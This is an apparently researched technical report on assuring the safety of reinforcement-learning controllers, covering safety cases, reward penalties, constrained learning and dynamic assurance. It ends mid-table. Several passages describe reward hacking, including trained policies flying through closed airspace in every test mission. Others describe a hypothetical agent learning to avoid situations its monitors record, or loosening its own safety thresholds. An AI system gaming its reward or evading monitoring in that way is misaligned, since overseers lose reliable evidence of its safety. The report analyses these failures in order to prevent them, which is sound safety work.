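# Safety assurance for reinforcement learning systems: technical and social challenges

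## Reinforcement learning and what it means to assure safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers use it when they know what a machine should achieve but cannot write down how to achieve it, as in steering a vehicle past obstacles whose positions keep changing or adjusting a septic patient's treatment from hour to hour. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A policy that acts on a real process is called a learned controller. This report covers controllers that act on physical and clinical processes, not language models trained with RL.

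Safety assurance is the work of showing that such a controller is safe enough to use. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) plan for allowing machine learning in aircraft, uses the term for all the activities and documents that give "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Justification is the key part of this definition, because a controller may be safe without anyone being able to show it. RL often creates this situation, partly because of how the learning works.

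### The learning loop

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, use a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. There are also eight unsafe zones, where hazards such as radiation or magnetism could spoil the cargo. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses them at a constant rate, whatever it does.

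At each discrete time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$. For this vehicle, the state consists of 48 range sensor readings, with 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle, spaced 22.5 degrees apart. The agent then takes an action $a_t$, which sets the speeds of the left and right wheels, each between −1 and 1. The environment moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$, a single number. This repeats until the vehicle reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time.

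The reward at each step is the distance that the vehicle has just closed towards the goal, multiplied by a scaling constant, less a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for a collision. But the agent does not simply take whatever pays best at the next step, since a short detour now may avoid a collision later. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define as the average of a discounted sum of rewards. Written out term by term, it is:

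$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^{2} r_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rewards for the first three actions, and the sum continues to the end of the run. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by how likely each is. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for about 3.7 points instead of 10.

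Because reinforcement learning maximises average return, it can favour behaviour that occasionally causes accidents. If a collision takes ten points off a run's return, a vehicle that collides in one run out of twenty loses only half a point on average, ignoring discounting. Training will favour the driving that causes those collisions if it gains more than half a point on average in other ways.

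Imrie and colleagues train the vehicle with two neural networks. One, the critic, learns to predict the return that will follow a given action in a given state. The other, the actor, is the policy, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards actions for which the critic predicts a high return. The main difference from supervised learning, where the program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, is that nobody supplies the correct wheel speeds for any position. An RL agent learns from the results of its own actions, so it has to collide to learn how much a collision lowers the return.

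### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers use several everyday words in fixed senses. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". For a controller, it helps to think of a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, such as the vehicle travelling fast close to the obstacle. An accident is the unintended event in which the harm occurs, here the collision. If the vehicle narrowly misses the obstacle, the event is a near miss. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety management guidance (ASEMS, *Definitions*) describes a near miss as an unintended event that could have caused harm but did not.

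In ASEMS, risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Severity depends heavily on the setting. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, contrasts a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. In the delivery example, a collision endangers people only indirectly. Operators can recover a vehicle that has merely broken down, but a damaged one puts them at risk when they go out to fetch it.

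Engineers use a system's hazards to derive its safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what it must do or avoid. Imrie and colleagues require their vehicle to reach its goal with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions. They derived the 20-step limit from a structured review of how the system could deviate from its intended behaviour. A collision rate of one in ten would be unacceptable on a public road. The acceptable rate depends on how the system is used and the consequences of that use, and a learning algorithm cannot determine it.

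These requirements hold only under stated conditions. A system's operating domain is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the vehicle, this is a space with one obstacle and eight zones in random positions. Aircraft makers have long recorded operating conditions, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says the existing practice is not formal enough for machine learning, where the description must also determine which training data developers collect.

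The safety case brings all this together. ASEMS's *Safety Case* gives the British defence standard's definition, which is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram of claims and the evidence beneath them. Because the definition ties safety to a particular application and environment, nobody can certify a policy as safe in itself. A team that puts the delivery vehicle into a yard with moving forklifts needs a new case, even if the network's parameters have not changed.

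Research on "safe RL" uses the word "safe" differently. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings in the literature: consistent performance under varied conditions, respect for stated constraints, a reward that matches the true objective, and a working way for people to intervene. Recent work mostly concerns constraints and often uses the constrained Markov decision process, a model in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. Such a method can contribute evidence to a safety case, but it cannot show that the cost measures the right hazard, that the limit is low enough, or that the training conditions resemble those of use.

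### Where the usual chain of assurance breaks

Engineers justify the safety of conventional software level by level. An aircraft maker starts with requirements for the whole aircraft, derives requirements for each system from them, then for each item of hardware or software, and only then designs the item. Testing proceeds in the opposite direction, from item to system to aircraft. At every level, somebody can explain why the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, follows the same approach. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that the standard assumes engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements and can check each refinement against them.

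Suppose an engineer had programmed the delivery vehicle by hand, with a rule that stops both wheels when an obstacle sensor reads less than half a metre. A reviewer could trace the rule to the requirement on collisions, ask whether half a metre is enough at full speed, and write a test for that case. The learned version has no such rule. Its network consists of many numerical weights, and the FAA concedes that nobody can trace such weights to higher-level requirements, describing the links as "broken". The usual measures of test coverage also fail, because they count how much of a program the tests have exercised, and a single input exercises practically all of a neural network.

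So far this applies to any neural network, but RL adds difficulties of its own, most obviously with the reward. Bensalem et al. (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that, in control applications, developers have to translate safety and performance requirements into reward signals before a learning method can use them. The reward is then a poor substitute for a specification, because it only ranks outcomes and forbids none of them. It does, however, score every state that the vehicle can reach, which a set of labelled examples cannot do.

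The reward function is also easy to get wrong. The formula that Imrie and colleagues print subtracts a negative cost, so as printed, a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. The surrounding text shows that they meant a penalty, but a vehicle trained on the printed formula would probably have learned to drive at the obstacle. Subtler faults lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through behaviour that its designers did not want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to make every trip in reverse. It would score very well because the reward has no term for direction, but reversing could be dangerous, depending on how the vehicle carries its load.

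A further difficulty is that in RL the distribution of states depends on the policy, as *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) notes. Supervised learning usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, whatever the program does with them. In RL, a cautious vehicle that stays far from the obstacle rarely meets states in which it is about to hit it, while a bolder one meets them often. Engineers therefore cannot compare candidate policies by testing them all on one fixed set of situations, because each policy affects which situations it meets once it is running. For the same reason, evidence about how often the old policy came near the obstacle may not hold after retraining.

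Small errors can also add up, since every action shapes the next observation. The clearest mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and suppose that a step can cost at most one unit. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the copy leaves the expert's track at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. Once off the track it may be in states that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it pays the full unit at every step, at most $T$ in all. The expected extra cost is then at most

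$$T\epsilon \times T = T^{2}\epsilon .$$

In a run of 250 steps with an error rate of one in 10,000, isolated errors would add 0.025 units of loss on average, while the upper bound is 6.25, 250 times as much. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the bound's squared term to feedback, in which the first errors carry the learner into unfamiliar states where further errors are more likely.

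*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested a controller that had learned to copy a teacher in a video game. On the teacher's own states, the controller chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time, a rate that would still produce about four departures from the teacher in 250 decisions. It agreed less often on the states it reached in its own play. Retraining it on those states reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with a shift in the states encountered. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim, because the retrained controller also fitted its own training data imperfectly.

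These results need care when applied to RL. The bound describes the worst case, and a vehicle that can brake and reorient itself will do far better. An RL agent also trains on states that its own policy produces, so unlike a pure imitator, it practices recovering from its own mistakes. The problem returns when conditions in use push the vehicle into states that were rare in training. Accuracy on single decisions is therefore weak evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge whole sequences of steps, because it is hard to label a single action in a given state as safe or unsafe.

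### Learning in a simulator, on the real system, or not at all

Where a system learns determines who is harmed by its errors. In a simulator, a collision wastes only a fraction of a second of computing. Imrie and colleagues planned an initial 500 training episodes, each with the goal, zones and obstacle in new random positions, and could let the vehicle crash any number of times. Developers of physical systems usually train this way, but the simulator differs from the real system, a problem known as the simulation-to-reality gap. For example, a policy can come to depend on simulated wheels that never slip or simulated sensors that never pick up a stray reflection. Imrie and colleagues ask that the simulator reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating domain and present sensor data in the form that the deployed system will receive. They don't measure the gap in their own example, because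 the vehicle exists only in simulation and they leave a physical robot to future work.

Training on the real system avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but to improve, the agent must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This may mean dented bodywork if the agent is driving a vehicle, and on a hospital ward it would mean trying out doses on patients. Developers sometimes train the agent in simulation and then fine-tune it briefly on the real system.

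Such difficulties kept RL largely out of practical use for years. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine obstacles. Two concerned data: learning from the fixed logs of an older controller, and learning on the real system from few samples. Four concerned the task itself: large continuous ranges of states and actions, safety constraints that the agent must rarely or never violate, conditions that it cannot fully observe, and poorly specified rewards. The other three concerned operation: operators want explanations, decisions must be made in real time, and sensors, actuators or rewards may lag.

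After training, developers can freeze the controller so that its parameters no longer change in use. The FAA calls such a system "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which keeps adapting while it operates. Engineers can assess a frozen controller before it enters service, much as they assess other software. If they use data recorded in service to train a better version, that version goes through assurance again, which limits how often they can update. A controller that keeps learning has no settled version to assess. The FAA believes assurance would then have to address the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic and notes that such a system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance.

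Freezing a policy does not stop the system's hardware and environment from changing. Tyres wear, sensors age, warehouses change their layouts, and hospitals see different patients. A frozen controller can therefore drift out of its operating domain even though its code is unchanged. The FAA expects developers to consider from the start the full range of conditions that the product will meet over its life.

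Regulators have been late to cover RL in their guidance. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning deals mainly with supervised learning and defers RL to a later edition. EASA did the same in its first proposal for rules on AI in aviation, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. EASA (2026) added RL in Proposed Issue 03, on which it invited comments until 12 August 2026. The draft also covers advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

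## The overall argument that a learned controller is acceptably safe

A team assuring a learned controller needs an overall argument before it can tell which evidence to collect. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), John Bragg of the defence company MBDA and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed one for controllers that keep learning while they operate. They set out the claims but left the evidence to later work, so the paper is only an outline of a safety case.

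### The claims and how they connect

Bragg and Habli draw their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical language that originated at York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) sets out its rules. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how lower claims support a higher one. A circle refers to evidence, such as a test report. Other shapes hold the context that defines a claim's terms and the assumptions that the authors deliberately leave unsupported. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped. Arrows join the shapes, and no chain of arrows may lead from a claim back to itself.

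The top claim, G1, is that the RL system is acceptably safe. Its context has to define "acceptably safe", "system" and "environment". For the delivery vehicle, that would include its collision limit and operating domain. The strategy under this claim, S1, is to argue from the ways the system can reconfigure itself, i.e. change its behaviour as a result of learning.

Four claims support the strategy. G2 is that the system is in a safe configuration, meaning that the vehicle's present policy meets its safety requirements. G3 is that the system reconfigures safely, so that when a reward or penalty changes the policy, it introduces no new hazardous behaviour, such as making every trip in reverse. G4 is that the system can move safely into a fail-safe state when safe reconfiguration is impossible. The vehicle would have to brake from full speed without hitting anything or stopping in a zone that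 spoils its cargo. G5 concerns the fail-safe state itself. The vehicle cannot drive into the obstacle while parked, but it still loses energy, so somebody must eventually fetch it.

In GSN, the claims below a goal are supposed to be jointly sufficient for it. But the vehicle cannot be driving normally and standing in its fail-safe state at the same moment, so the argument makes sense only as a proof by cases: at every moment the system is in one of four configurations, each configuration is safe, and therefore the system is always safe. This requires the four configurations to cover everything that can happen, and the system to leave a configuration as soon as it stops being safe. If the vehicle rolls onto a wet floor and its wheels begin to slip, its policy is the same as before, but the evidence for G2 may no longer apply, and the vehicle will carry on unless something detects the slipping.

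### Seven open problems

Bragg and Habli list seven challenges and connect each one to the parts of the argument that it affects.

| Challenge | Question | Part of the argument affected |
|---|---|---|
| Societal acceptance | Whose values should the system embody? | Context: what is acceptable, and to whom |
| Risk and benefit | Do the benefits outweigh the safety risks, and is that enough? | Safe configuration (G2), safe reconfiguration (G3) |
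| Cost and reward | How can the agent learn from bad outcomes that must still be safe? | Safe configuration (G2), safe reconfiguration (G3) |
| Monitoring and feedback | How does the system determine that it must reconfigure? | Safe reconfiguration (G3), safe transition (G4) |
| Limits on learning | Is learning safe only under constraints? | Safe configuration (G2), safe reconfiguration (G3) |
| Failing safe | When and how should the system fail safe? | Safe transition (G4), fail-safe state (G5), context |
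| Intelligent safety | How can the system update its own safety case and explain its choices? | The whole argument |

The reconfiguration claim attracts the most challenges, and Bragg and Habli see reasons both for and against restricting learning tightly. Strict limits make a system easier to analyse before use, but they may also stop the agent from discovering the safest course of action through minor harm, as a child learns from a slight burn not to touch hot surfaces. Bragg and Habli conclude that excessive constraints could reduce overall safety. This can happen when a constraint covers only one hazard. For example, a vehicle forbidden to come anywhere near the obstacle may detour through the unsafe zones. The burn analogy is a weaker argument because it supports learning from harm only when the harm is minor. Bragg and Habli therefore suggest a simulated learning environment, although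 differences between simulation and reality limit this approach.

On risk and benefit, Bragg and Habli point out that a wrong decision is not always unsafe. For example, a vehicle that takes a needlessly long route does no harm. They add that people often make poor safety decisions too, so a learned controller might improve on them in most situations. That comparison requires accident rates for both people and learned controllers, which they do not give.

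Their example of failing safe is a car that should hand control to its human driver, but it may be safer for the system to keep control until the car has slowed down. For those few seconds, the fail-safe plan depends on the controller that is no longer fit to continue. A designer who accepts this plan has to show that the controller can still slow the car when other parts of its behaviour have become unreliable.

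### Adapting, and what is left of it in a frozen controller

The emphasis on reconfiguration comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's contrast between two ways of thinking about safety. Safety-I assumes that accidents result from identifiable failures of particular components. Engineers predict those failures, for example with fault trees that trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and then constrain the design to prevent them. The safety case remains valid as long as the predictions hold. Safety-II treats safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, including ones nobody predicted, and aims for as many things as possible to go right.

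Bragg and Habli think Safety-I has limited use for machine learning, since nobody can foresee every state of a system that learns. They see RL as closer to Safety-II, because an agent adjusts to the results of its actions much as people do in daily life. But an RL agent adjusts to increase its reward, which makes things go right only if the reward measures the right things. For example, a vehicle that learns during use to save time by squeezing through a narrow gap has adapted to its surroundings, but it may also have become more dangerous.

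The argument changes considerably if the controller is frozen, which is the case that matters most for approval at present. If the delivery vehicle's policy changes only when its developers retrain it, rewards no longer alter its behaviour during a mission, so G3 as Bragg and Habli describe it does not apply. The vehicle may still switch between modes without learning, for instance by halving its top speed when a sensor fails. Engineers can specify such changes in advance and test them, which is ordinary Safety-I work.

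The remaining part of G3 is the claim that the developers introduce no new hazardous behaviour when they replace version 1 of the policy with version 2. They cannot determine this from the changed weights, and evidence from version 1 may not hold for version 2, so they have to show that version 2 is safe by arguing G2 again. Beyond that, they need only show that the changeover is safe, perhaps because they install new versions while the vehicle is parked.

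Freezing the policy therefore removes the hardest part of G3, the claim that learning in use stays safe, but the argument then depends more on G4 and G5. A frozen policy can still steer round an obstacle in a position it never met in training, but it cannot learn to handle conditions outside its operating domain. Adaptation in Hollnagel's sense then has to come from people, who notice, for example, that the wheels slip on a new floor, withdraw the vehicle and retrain it.

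Developers can automate part of the check on new versions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of machine learning in operation, few of which concern physical control. It describes release pipelines that automatically block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. Many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings. Such a pipeline catches only the faults that its thresholds measure, so one with a threshold on collisions would still release the update that produced the reversing vehicle.

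The developers must freeze every learned component, including any they buy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers generative AI, where a supplier may change a model without notice, so the system's owner cannot assume that the assured configuration stays fixed. A vehicle with a bought-in vision network would have the same weakness if the supplier could update that network remotely.

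### Keeping the safety case current

Even a completely frozen system operates in surroundings that change, and engineers disagree about what this means for its safety case. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that teams should seldom revise the argument after a system enters service, because a need to revise it shows that it was invalid from the start. By contrast, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) makes the case a means of managing safety throughout the system's life.

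Their proposal has three principles, which Bragg and Habli adopt. Operators should keep computing how much confidence to place in the safety claims, and revise the reasoning as operations continue. The safety case should be more formal than the usual document, so that software can process it. People and software should share the work. The cycle in Habli's slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, has four stages: identifying the sources of uncertainty, monitoring them, analysing the data and responding.

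*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, says the safety argument must never be invalid after deployment, but also treats field data as the main reason to improve it. The team can do both by revising the argument while an assumption is weakening, before it fails. For example, if the vehicle's braking distance grows slowly as its tyres wear, the team can lower the speed limit before the claim about collisions becomes false. If an assumption fails suddenly, the team has no time to do this and must rely on the fail-safe state.

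Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how the computing might work. Their example is a simulated car function that detects traffic cones with a neural network, without RL. They describe confidence in a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. After $r$ favourable observations and $s$ unfavourable ones, these are:

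$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

In tests before use, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. In operation, a monitor examines video in windows of ten frames. It counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

Suppose three of the ten frames in a window are violations. If the team just added the window's counts to the test results, belief would fall only from 0.956 to 0.955, because there are so many test results. Herd and Heinemann want belief to respond to a violation at once. They first lower the initial confidence to allow for doubts about the test data. Then, after adding each window's counts, they shift belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. In their simulation, belief drops promptly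 when the network misses cones and recovers slowly afterwards.

The result is useful as an alarm, but it is not the probability that the claim is true, because the designers set the size of the penalty by how strongly they want to react. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, although a cone hidden in one second of video is often still hidden in the next. A more practical obstacle is that the monitor compares the network's detections with the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road.

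In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) stay with conventional probability. They use counts from operation to update the estimates in a model of the system's defences against accidents, then recalculate the overall risk and compare it with an approved baseline. Their method suits regulators better because it shows whether the system's risk is still at the level they accepted. However, the method responds more slowly to rare events, for the reason the cone example illustrates.

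Neither method determines when a system must go back for approval. Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators to watch the live figures, while regulators may prefer periodic summaries and an audit trail. It would be reasonable to let operators narrow the operating domain without approval, for instance by stopping night missions, because this usually only removes situations the case already covered. A new policy or a wider domain needs a new argument. To limit how much of the old case they redo, developers must know which evidence depended on which assumption. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating cases during operation generally lack strong links to the verification done at design time, and proposes a framework in which the case and the system develop together.

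*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* reports that dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications, and develops the idea for robots that work beside people. These robots are a good place to start because their force and speed are easy to check against limits while they run.

### A system that writes its own safety case

Bragg and Habli take the idea further, to an RL system that produces its own safety argument and evidence. They call this "idealised, though highly contentious", but consider it because people may be unable to keep up with the system. The developers of AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, could not explain many of its moves. If a controller's behaviour keeps changing in ways its developers do not understand, the indicators they chose beforehand may stop being the right ones.

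One fault can corrupt both the vehicle's behaviour and the evidence that it is safe. If the vehicle's sensors miss glass, it will drive into a glass door and also record that the way was clear. Confidence in a safety case built on those records would grow until the crash. GSN's ban on circular support does not prevent this, because a diagram can have no loops even if all its evidence comes from the same faulty sensor. The danger would be greater if the agent earned reward for a high confidence score, because it might learn to avoid the situations in which its monitors record violations, whether or not those are the dangerous ones.

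The risk of letting software update the safety argument depends on what it may change. In Herd and Heinemann's method, people write the claims and set the thresholds, and the software recalculates the confidence in those claims. Other researchers have studied software that modifies the argument itself when it detects a hazard. Letting software reduce confidence or stop the vehicle carries little risk beyond lost working time. Letting it relax a threshold or drop a claim gives the system some control over how safe it has to be. There is little reason to allow this for a frozen controller, because its developers can revise the argument with each new release.

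### Safety cases as paperwork

All of this assumes that writing a safety case makes a system safer. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from a conventional aircraft, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which was one of the main subjects of the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

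In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looked back on the inquiry he led into the loss of Nimrod XV230. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the manufacturer, and nobody at the aircraft's home base helped write it. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one, a bay with no fire suppression where fuel ran close to hot pipes. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the review's explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

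Haddon-Cave calls such cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their authors argue that a system is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He warns that GSN can encourage this, because the diagram starts with the desired conclusion. Bragg and Habli's G1 has that form. For a learned controller, the equivalent of 30 years of flying would be a high average return over millions of simulated runs, after which a team might regard the rest as a formality. Researchers at York suggested to the inquiry that authors should argue that the risks are controlled and say where they are not.

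Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, renaming them "Risk Cases", and giving a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment. This advice also applies well to learned controllers. For example, warehouse staff know which floors get wet, while the engineers who trained the policy may never have visited the building.

Independent review is a common answer to the criticism that safety cases become paperwork, but the flawed Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, according to an extract from the Nimrod review on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Reviewers therefore need the skill and authority to challenge the argument, as well as independence from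 the people who wrote it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

A more promising answer is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the case. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. The current GSN standard has notation for defeaters and recommends examining the case critically through argument and counter-argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses how to characterise and manage defeaters. For a physical version of the delivery vehicle, one defeater might concern its range sensors, which point in directions 22.5 degrees apart. If each sensor measures along a thin line, neighbouring lines are almost 0.8 metres apart at two metres from the vehicle, and a narrow post could stand between them undetected. The team must then show that the sensors' fields overlap, test the vehicle with posts, or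 exclude posts from the operating domain.

Some defeaters can also guide monitoring. Herd and Heinemann describe earlier work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who attach to each defeater the counter-evidence that would confirm it in operation, so that a monitor can look for that evidence. A team can undermine this approach by writing defeaters that are easy to rebut. It also cannot list dangers that none of its members have thought of, which is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the defeaters.

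Whether safety cases make systems safer is largely untested. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, judge the evidence for their value to be poor, since it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They accept confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a credible objection. They also raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers think harder about their systems. If so, using software to write the case would remove much of the benefit. The main alternative they mention is to follow detailed, prescriptive standards for each kind of product. Such standards don't yet exist for most learned controllers, and even EASA's guidance on RL is still a draft.

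## Building safety limits into rewards, costs and the controller's form

The way developers train a controller can provide part of the evidence for a safety case. They can penalise harm in the reward, give the training algorithm a separate limit on harm, or let the agent choose only among behaviours already shown to be safe. Each method gives a stronger guarantee than the one before, but also rests on more assumptions and leaves the agent less freedom to find good behaviour.

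### Penalties in the reward

In the delivery vehicle's reward, one collision costs as much as 100 steps in unsafe zones. The 10-point collision penalty also determines which risks pay off. Suppose a shortcut gains $g$ points and causes a collision with probability $p$. Ignoring discounting, the vehicle scores more on average by taking the shortcut whenever

$$p < \frac{g}{10}.$$

A shortcut worth two points therefore raises the expected reward whenever the collision probability is below 20%, although the vehicle's safety requirement allows collisions in at most 10% of missions. No penalty corresponds directly to that 10% limit, because the collision rate also depends on how often the vehicle meets such shortcuts and how many points each one is worth. Developers have to choose a penalty, train the policy, count the collisions and try again.

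When a reward combines task success with safety, the exchange rate between them can be surprising. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) train policies to plan simulated air strikes. Their reward gives up to 0.40 for destroying the targets and up to 0.35 for the survival of the crewed aircraft, plus some smaller terms. With four crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the reward by 0.0875, which the policy can make up by destroying another 22% of the target value. A mission that destroys every target and loses every aircraft scores 0.42 before deductions for lost decoys and exposure to air defences, while cancelling the mission scores about 0.34. Bagci and colleagues add separate limits to protect the crews, but a policy trained on this reward alone could learn to sacrifice them.

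Raising the collision penalty too far may teach a vehicle to stand still, because an untrained vehicle collides often and can learn early on that any movement is bad.

A heavier penalty also has no effect on behaviour that the reward leaves out, and such omissions are how reward hacking usually arises. The vehicle that makes every trip in reverse is imagined, but Bagci and colleagues measured a real case. They deliberately left closed airspace out of the reward and counted it only in a separate safety cost. In one scenario, the policies trained on reward alone flew through closed airspace in all 600 test missions, although the forbidden route earned only about 0.035 more reward than a legal one.

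Reward hacking can also occur when a term is present but badly written. Suppose the designers had rewarded the delivery vehicle for every metre it moved towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The vehicle could then collect unlimited reward by driving back and forth. Imrie and colleagues avoid this by using the change in distance, which is negative when the vehicle retreats. The gains and losses then cancel over a closed loop, again ignoring discounting. Designers can fix each fault once they notice it, but every term they add needs a weight that sets how it trades off against the others.

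### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates harm from reward. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 0 otherwise. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the training problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

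Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, calculated the same way, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Many algorithms solve this problem by turning the limit back into a price. They form the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then adjusts the price according to the average cost $\hat J_C$ in the latest batch of runs. In its simplest form the adjustment is

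$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 20 steps in unsafe zones, the vehicle currently averages 60, and $\eta$ is 0.001. One update raises the price of a step from, say, 0.10 to 0.14. The price keeps rising until the average falls to 20, and it drifts back towards zero if the vehicle stays well below the limit. The developer sets a limit that a safety engineer can discuss, and the algorithm finds the exchange rate. But the price rises only after the vehicle has exceeded the limit, so the method allows violations during training, and a policy may still be over the limit when training stops.

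A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose a delivery vehicle must spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones on any mission. A CMDP with a limit of 20 accepts a vehicle that spends 15 steps there on every mission, which meets the requirement. It also accepts one that breaks the requirement by spending 150 steps there on one mission in ten and none on the rest, because the average is still 15. A vehicle with an average of about 15 could even break the requirement on 71% of its missions, by spending 21 steps in the zones on each of those and none on the others.

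Discounting can make the comparison misleading. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and both vehicles enter the zone at the start of the mission, the expected discounted cost is about 14.0 for the first and only 7.8 for the second. The second vehicle then appears safer even though it breaks the requirement, because most of the 150 steps are heavily discounted.

Gu and colleagues list stricter constraints, including one on the probability that a run's total cost stays within the limit and others that apply at every step. Developers can also give a mission a cost of 1 if it exceeds 20 steps and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the share of missions that break the requirement, here 0% and 10%. This removes the problem within a mission, but the expected cost is still an average over easy and hard missions.

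### Constrained and unconstrained learners in simulated air missions

Bagci and colleagues tested how much this matters in a wargame simulator called Command: Modern Operations. The policy makes one decision per mission, choosing from 8,640 plans, many of which amount to standing down. A fixed script then flies the chosen plan. A mission counts as a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving one returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. With four or six crewed aircraft, a single loss is a violation. At most 5% of missions may be violations.

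They trained each of seven learners three times, with different random seeds, on 8,000 missions spread over five scenarios. They then flew 200 new missions per scenario with every trained policy, for a total of 3,000 per learner. They ran this test twice, once with each policy's most probable plan and once with plans sampled according to the policy's probabilities.

| Learner | What it limits | Violations, most probable plan | Violations, sampled plans | Worst result in one scenario, most probable plan | Missions that did not go ahead with the attack, most probable plan |
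|---|---|---|---|---|---|
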